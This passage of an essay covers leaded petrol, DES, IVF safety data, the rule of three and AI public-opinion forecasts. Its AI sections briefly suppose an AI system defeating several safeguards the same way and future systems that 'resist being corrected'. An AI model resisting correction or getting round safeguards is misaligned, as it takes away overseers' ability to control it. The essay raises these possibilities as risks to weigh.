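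The government did not fund the research, and for the next 40 years the manufacturers paid for all of it. Lead almost disappeared as a public issue. The abstract of *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that when Americans began to use less leaded petrol, the amount of lead in their blood closely followed the decline. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’* quotes an estimate that ending its use will prevent more than a million premature deaths a year.

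The medical case involved diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. Experiments in the late 1930s had already shown that it could cause cancer in animals. In 1953 a trial in Chicago with about 1,600 women found that it did not prevent miscarriages, but doctors continued to prescribe it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight young women in Boston with a very rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy women. That year the Food and Drug Administration warned doctors against prescribing DES to pregnant women.

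About one in 1,000 daughters exposed to DES developed the cancer, usually in their teens or twenties. About 800 women took DES in the Chicago trial, and they would have had roughly 400 daughters, so the expected number of cancers was 0.4. Even if the researchers had followed every child for 25 years, they would probably have seen no cases.

These three cases can't show how often ignored warnings come true. The European Environment Agency chose asbestos and leaded petrol for its reports because the early warnings had proved right. Nobody counted the factory inspectors' warnings about dusts that turned out to be harmless.

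### The health of IVF children

Early critics feared that IVF would damage children before birth, as the drug DES had. There have since been more than ten million IVF births, and most of the children are healthy, although some risks are higher than usual.

*Reproductive Technologies and the Risk of Birth Defects* (Davies, Moore and colleagues, 2012) compared about 6,200 births after assisted conception in South Australia with about 300,000 others. It found birth defects in 8.3% of the first group and 5.8% of the second. After adjustment for differences between the mothers, such as age, standard IVF no longer carried a clear extra risk. The odds of a defect were still 57% higher with ICSI, a newer technique in which a single sperm is injected into the egg. Birth defects were also more common among babies of infertile women who conceived without treatment, so infertility itself probably explains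 part of the difference.

The results on cancer are reassuring so far. In Britain, Williams and colleagues (2013) counted 108 cancers among 106,000 children born after assisted conception, where about 110 would be expected at national rates. But they followed the children for less than seven years on average.

IVF babies are more likely to be born early or underweight, partly because doctors used to transfer several embryos at once, which led to many twins and triplets. Clinics have reduced this risk by transferring one embryo at a time. Sargisian and colleagues (2024) found major heart defects in 1.84% of Nordic children born after assisted conception and 1.15% of other children. A few rare genetic growth disorders are also more common after IVF. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, turned 48 in 2026, so nobody knows yet whether IVF affects health in old age.

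The fear of widespread serious damage from IVF has therefore been largely wrong, and its acceptance was warranted in that respect. But most Americans approved of IVF after a single IVF birth, long before there was enough evidence to know whether the fear was justified. A study would need about 1,600 births in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in birth defects from 5.8% to 8.3%.

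### Telling warranted from premature acceptance

To judge whether acceptance of a technology was warranted, it helps to ask whether anyone could have observed the feared harm. Looking safe early on isn't enough, since both IVF and leaded petrol did. Parents and doctors notice most serious birth defects, and hospitals record them. But nobody can tell just by looking at a child exposed to lead that the child would otherwise have scored a few points higher on an intelligence test. Finding that out takes blood samples, comparison groups and funding.

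Acceptance is also warranted only if the technology has been used enough, and for long enough, that the harm would have appeared. If safeguards prevented the harm, its absence is a reason to keep them, though people often treat it as a reason to drop them.

Safety data have no bearing on moral objections, such as Kass's objection to cloning or the belief that destroying an embryo is killing a person. People with such objections are not being irrational when they ignore the data.

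| Case | Was the harm observable? | Enough use and time? | Did safeguards help? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Mostly not | No | There were few | Harm |
| Recombinant DNA, 1980 | Yes, if it caused an outbreak | For common accidents, not for rare ones | Possibly | Mostly harm |
| IVF, 2026 | Mostly | For childhood, not for old age | Yes, fewer embryos per transfer | Harm, and destroying embryos |
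| Human cloning, 2026 | Yes | No | Bans discourage attempts | Both |

### What a clean record can prove

The rarer the feared harm, the more use without incident is needed to justify less concern. Statisticians call the 3/n limit that applied to the recombinant DNA studies the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when other surgeons reported a series of operations without complications.

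For 1,000 trouble-free trials, the limit is

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

A failure rate of 0.3% is good news if a failure means a spelling mistake. But a system with that rate would fail 3,000 times a day if people used it a million times a day. Showing that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million uses would take three million uses without one.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the rule holds only if the trials are independent and the chance of failure stays constant. For example, the study of 252 people exposed to leaded petrol could at best show that the rate of poisoning within a few months was no more than 1.2%. It could set no upper limit on the rate of harm that takes ten years to appear. The rule also fails if someone changes the system after the thousandth trial, because the old record is then evidence about the new version only to the extent that both would fail for the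 same reasons.

A further limitation is that the rule ignores everything people knew before the trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining that knowledge with the record, and warns that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a machine has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw would cause a disaster once in 1,000 uses. After 1,000 uses without a disaster, the chance that the flaw exists is

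(0.1 × 0.999^1000) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000) ≈ 4%

If the flaw would cause a disaster only once in 100,000 uses, the clean record lowers the chance that the flaw exists from 10% to 9.9%. The same record should reassure people a good deal about common failures but hardly at all about rare ones.

### Has AI earned more trust?

Experience with everyday uses of AI is a good reason to worry less about some harms. If a chatbot's advice often poisoned people who followed it, hospitals would soon notice. Developers can also repeat the same test on a system thousands of times, which nobody can do with a pregnancy, and they can correct or withdraw a faulty system faster than a country can replace its cars. Newer systems may be safer than older ones as well as more capable.

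Staying alarmed without good reason also does harm. Mazur lists wasted money, needless fear and a loss of credibility that leaves regulators less able to deal with the next real danger. Shoppers who avoided irradiated food missed a way to reduce food poisoning.

Experience can help people estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, if they measure the steps leading to it. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is one in a million, which is too small to measure directly in 1,000 trials. But 1,000 trials of each safeguard would produce about ten failures apiece, enough to roughly estimate each failure rate. The safeguards may not fail independently, however, because an AI system able to defeat one might defeat the others in the same way.

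The strongest reason not to relax about AI is that systems become more capable each year, and good behavior by a system that could not have caused a catastrophe is poor evidence about one that could. A million conversations with one model also aren't independent trials, since every copy has the same flaws. They are good evidence about ordinary conversations, but they might never include the situation in which a flaw matters.

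Rapid change also recreates the problem that delayed action on asbestos. It might take ten years to learn how relying on chatbots in primary school affects teenagers' reasoning. By then children would be using very different systems, and companies could reasonably say that the results were out of date. They might be right, just as asbestos factories really had become less dusty. But nobody would know until another generation of children had grown up using the newer systems.

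AI's safety record is also hard to interpret because developers test their systems and train them to refuse dangerous requests, so the absence of a disaster may partly reflect those efforts. Human extinction could never appear in a safety record, because no one would be left to record it. Asbestos workers overlooked a similar gap when they pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that the job was safe, since the workers who had died were missing from that group.

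Some objections to AI don't depend on its safety. Researchers can test whether children who use AI learn less, but not whether it is good for people to leave important decisions to machines, even ones that decide well.

Mazur's signs of a valid warning are mixed for AI. Many warnings about AI come from scientists at recognized institutions, which counts in their favor, but many also come from campaigners. Mazur also found that warnings were more likely to be true when they appeared in isolation, and warnings about AI come amid many other fears about technology.

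AI's record so far can therefore justify relaxing about particular harms from particular systems, but it provides very little evidence about catastrophic risk from more capable ones. Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into regulation. The American guidelines for recombinant DNA worked roughly this way, starting strict and loosening in steps as experience accumulated. An AI testing law could reflect the difference between familiar and more capable systems by allowing lighter checks for systems with long records and requiring full testing again whenever a developer added substantially new abilities.

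## Forecasts of public opinion on AI

People who follow AI closely have expected the public to see it as a national problem sooner than it has. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a forecasting survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. One question asked what percentage of Americans would name "advancement of computers/technology" when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%.

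In a poll of 1,200 people, 0.625% is seven or eight people, and 2% is 24. The outcome is the average of Gallup's last four monthly results. Gallup rounds to whole percentages and prints an asterisk for anything below half a percent, so the exact average depends on the number the organizers substitute for the asterisks.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, came closer. The Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* gives an estimate of 1.15%. Metaculus also put the question to an AI safety student group at Harvard in February 2025, and ten forecasters there arrived at 1.24%. Repeating the figure from late 2024 would have been more accurate than any of these forecasts.

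| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Estimate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change from late 2024 | 0.38% | −0.2 |
| Metaculus | 1.15% | +0.5 |
| Harvard student group | 1.24% | +0.6 |
| AI Digest survey (median) | 2% | +1.4 |

The people in the AI Digest survey were fairly good at forecasting AI itself. They expected the best system to score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion instead of the $16 billion they expected, and overestimated how fast public attention to AI would grow.

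Three-quarters of the forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, and their worry may have misled them into expecting the public to become worried too. Some of those who forecast more than 5% thought job losses and safety fears would alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that many of the rest just picked a small round number.

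Expecting rapid progress in AI didn't necessarily lead to this mistake. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for forecasting very rapid progress, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that its staff did particularly well on the question about public attention, compared with other forecasters.

Small betting markets did no better. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* listed a 22% chance that technology would reach 1% in Gallup's poll before the end of 2025. *Will American opinion of AI improve* listed a 21% chance that it would reach 5%. Technology reached 1% in Gallup's December poll but never came close to 5%.

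The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. These two forecasts score 0.61 and 0.04, an average of 0.33, while someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. The two prices also make little sense together, although they may date from different days, because they imply that if technology reached 1%, it would almost certainly reach 5%.

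### Forecasts that are still open

Forecasters on Metaculus still expect a large jump in public attention. The estimate for January 2028 in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) is 19.3%, from 136 forecasters. At another time, it was 11.7%, from 96 forecasters.

Either figure would make AI one of the country's leading concerns. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, 10% of Americans named immigration, 13% named inflation and 1% named technology. Only complaints about the government, at 30%, exceeded 19.3%. Metaculus normally displays the median forecast, so its forecasters think a rise of this size is about as likely as not. Yet they list only reasons to doubt it, such as that technology has stayed below half a percent for three years and that even major issues get low percentages on this question.

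Forecasts that AI will become more salient could still be right, because AI has started to rise on other measures of salience. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a poll in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the past year than any other. Whether such a forecast comes true can therefore depend on which poll question is used to judge it.

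Bets on whether people will like AI more or less are spread widely. YouGov asks Americans whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* is a market on the final YouGov poll of 2026. In the last poll before the market opened, the drawbacks led by 11 points. Traders gave about a 34% chance that the drawbacks would lead by more than 20 points, and about a 15% chance that the benefits would draw level or lead. They gave the remaining 51% or so to a drawbacks lead of 20 points or less, so the market mostly predicted that opinion would stay roughly where it was.

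Manifold traders also doubted that Americans would become more positive about AI. In Gallup's polling, the share who think AI does more good than harm was 10% in 2023, 13% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Traders gave a 33% chance that it would rise by at least one point, to 13% or more, in 2026.

### Calculating a base rate

None of these forecasters had to show how they reached their numbers. A base-rate forecast is easier to check because it starts from how often something happened in similar cases. The forecaster has to specify the outcome, the date and the wording of the question before counting those cases.

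Suppose the outcome to forecast is that in 2030, when Pew repeats its question about AI in daily life, 42% or fewer of Americans answer that they are more concerned than excited. That would be ten points below the 52% Pew found in both 2023 and 2026. The 2030 date allows seven years for concern to fade after its jump in 2023.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple rule for turning a list of past cases into a probability. If k of n cases had the outcome, the chance that the next one will is

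(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that before we see any cases, every underlying rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaging the possible rates, with more weight on those that fit the record better, gives

∫ p^(k+1) (1 − p)^(n−k) dp ÷ ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dp = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. In effect, the rule adds two imaginary cases to the list, one with the outcome and one without. With no cases at all it gives 50%. If three cases out of three had the outcome it gives 80%, because three cases are too few to justify certainty.

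### Famous panics

Someone asked to list technologies that once frightened people might name printed books, recorded music, film, radio crime dramas, comic books, television, IVF and recombinant DNA. It would be natural to code concern about all eight as having faded. Laplace's rule would then give a probability of (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%, that concern about AI will fade.

The coding is generous in labeling fears "faded". Pollsters didn't track most of them, so the label often means only that nobody talks about them now. IVF had majority support in the first American poll that described it. Nobody knows whether public concern about recombinant DNA ever fell, and a stricter coder might label it "revived" because disputes over genetically modified crops followed. Recoding that one case would lower the forecast to 80%.

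A bigger problem is that fears may get onto the list because they faded. People remember the panic over comic books because it now looks quaint. Nuclear power frightened people too, but it rarely appears in lists of silly panics. If so, the share of listed fears that faded will be near 90% regardless of how often fears fade in general.

### Cases chosen by a rule

A better list would follow a rule that doesn't mention how the cases ended. For example, include a technology if pollsters asked a broad public about it after it had become controversial, and kept asking the same or nearly the same question for at least seven years. Code it as faded if opposition fell, or support rose, by at least ten points within those seven years. Five of the cases with long-running polls fit:

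| Case | Start | Next seven years | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | 1979 | Opposition to new plants rose from 43% to 65% by 1983 | Hardened |
| IVF, Australia | 1981 | Approval dipped from 77% and stayed slightly lower | Persisted, at a low level |
| GM food, Europe | 1999 | Support did not recover | Persisted |
| Human cloning, United States | 2001 | About nine in ten still did not accept it | Persisted |
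| Nuclear power, Japan | 2013 | Most people still opposed restarting reactors | Persisted |

None of the five faded in time, so Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 14%.

The gap between 90% and 14% comes from how the cases were selected for each list, not from the lists being short. Concern faded in all eight cases on one list, which under Laplace's assumption leaves only a 5% chance that the true rate is below 72%. It faded in none of the five cases on the other, which leaves only a 5% chance that the true rate is above 39%.

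But the rule favors lasting disputes, because pollsters tend to keep asking about things people still argue over. American pollsters did not keep repeating one question about IVF, for instance, so IVF qualifies only because of the Australian polls. The rule therefore probably misses fears that faded quickly, and 14% is probably too low. Two of the five cases also concern nuclear power, so they are not fully independent, and the outcomes of all five were already well known when the rule was written. A fairer test would have one person collect every technology that newspapers warned about in, say, 1975 and 1995, and another person look up what happened to opinion.

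The forecast also depends on the deadline for concern to fade. Japanese support for restarting reactors jumped about ten years after the polls began. With a ten-year deadline, Japan would count as a case where concern faded, and the forecast would double to 29%.

The 14% figure is a much better starting point than the other because the cases behind it, though few and imperfect, could have come out differently.

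### What sets AI apart

A forecaster can adjust a base rate for features that the past cases mostly lacked. This is easiest with odds. A 14% chance is odds of 1 to 6, and each feature multiplies the odds by a factor. A factor less than 1 makes fading less likely. The factors below are illustrative guesses.

| Feature of AI | Factor |
|---|---|
| Its own developers warn about it | 0.8 |
| The technology keeps changing | 0.6 |
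| More than a billion people use it | 1.5 |
| It threatens jobs | 0.7 |

The public can't easily dismiss AI developers' warnings as ignorance. But the scientists who developed recombinant DNA also warned about it, and their later reassurances helped end the political fight. AI developers could change their minds too, so the factor for their warnings is close to 1.

Rapid change gets a lower factor because people can't get used to something that changes every year. Wide use gets the only factor above 1 because people who depend on AI have a reason to accept it, although national concern has not fallen as use has grown. Job losses get a factor below 1 because workers' fear of being replaced by technology is growing, as Saad found.

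Together, the factors multiply the odds by about 0.5, which lowers the forecast from 14% to 8%. If the forecast is based on the famous panics instead, the same factors lower it from 90% to 82%. The features that people usually argue about therefore change the odds by a factor of two, while the choice of past cases changes them by a factor of 54. The factor of two is itself unreliable because the features overlap. For example, faster progress in AI also threatens more jobs, so multiplying those two factors partly counts the same effect twice.

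### Will today's attitudes carry over?

Pew will probably still ask about "artificial intelligence" in 2030, but the term may refer to something very different by then. Most people have encountered AI as a program that answers questions when asked. If they encounter systems that pursue their own tasks for weeks, make decisions and resist being corrected, their opinion of chatbots may not predict their reaction well. Opinion can also change quickly once a danger becomes visible. In early 2020, many people went from ignoring COVID-19 to reorganizing their lives around it within weeks, partly because they saw friends and neighbors taking it seriously.

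Public concern may grow less than this argument suggests. Many people already imagine more powerful machines when they hear "AI", because of films, and most Americans already say they are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If people are already reacting to the AI they imagine, its arrival will add less to their concern. It may also arrive gradually, giving them time to adjust. And more capable AI could bring benefits, such as new medicines, that make people like it more.

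Pollsters could start testing this by asking a random half of a sample about today's chatbots and the other half about a system that acts on its own for weeks. A large gap between the answers would suggest that opinion will shift when such systems become common. Until someone does this, the argument is a reason to be less confident that opinion will stay where it is, but it doesn't show which way opinion would move.

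### Illustrative probabilities for 2030

Forecasts of public opinion on AI depend heavily on whether AI causes a serious accident before the end of 2029, defined here as one in which an AI system's actions are the main cause of at least 100 deaths. The probabilities below illustrate how to build a forecast, and the reasoning behind them matters more than the exact numbers.

| Outcome in 2030 | Level in 2026 | If no serious accident | If a serious accident |
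|---|---|---|---|
| Concern falls: 42% or fewer are more concerned than excited (Pew) | 52% | 20% | 5% |
| Concern rises: 62% or more are (Pew) | 52% | 15% | 40% |
| Salience: technology, including AI, averages at least 5% as the top problem in the last four months (Gallup) | 1% or less | 25% | 40% |
| Support for safeguards: at least 75% want independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | 86% | 75% | 85% |
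| Support for a slowdown: at least half say AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% | 65% | 75% |

If the chance of a serious accident is 30%, the overall chance that concern falls is

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%

This estimate is higher than the adjusted 8% because the polled cases probably leave out fears that faded quickly. It would be too low if AI stopped changing so fast and few people lost their jobs to it. A Pew figure of 46% or 47% by 2028 would be an early sign that the estimate is too low. The 40% chance of a large rise after an accident is based on Three Mile Island, after which much of the new opposition lasted. It would be too high if people blamed one careless company rather than AI in general, or if the accident came early and opinion recovered, as it did in America after Fukushima.

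Laplace's rule gives a rough starting estimate for the salience forecast. Technology stayed well below 5% in Gallup's polls in 2024, in 2025 and in the first nine months of 2026. Counting these as three cases gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. AI's rise on other measures of salience justifies a slightly higher figure. An accident would raise the forecast only to 40%, because attention fades quickly and an accident in 2027 would get little of it by late 2030.

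A wave of layoffs could make the salience forecast too low, unless people who had lost work to AI answered "unemployment" instead.

Support for safety standards could fall the furthest and still be a majority, and the most likely cause of a decline is party conflict. If Republicans are a third of adults and their support fell by 35 points while everyone else's stayed the same, national support would drop by about 12 points, to 74%. The forecast would also be wrong if Americans came to believe the standards had let China take the lead.

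Public support for slowing AI development is less stable. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. If Congress passed a strict law, a thermostatic response could bring that share below half, even while support for keeping the law's standards stayed high. An accident could therefore raise the share at first, then lower it by leading to new laws.

The combined salience figures give AI just under a 30% chance of reaching 5% in late 2030. Metaculus forecasters give it about a 50% chance of passing 11.7% in January 2028, almost three years earlier. If Gallup finds 1% or 2% that month, people who follow AI closely will have overestimated the public's attention again, whereas 12% would mean that the illustration here relied too heavily on the quiet years before 2027.
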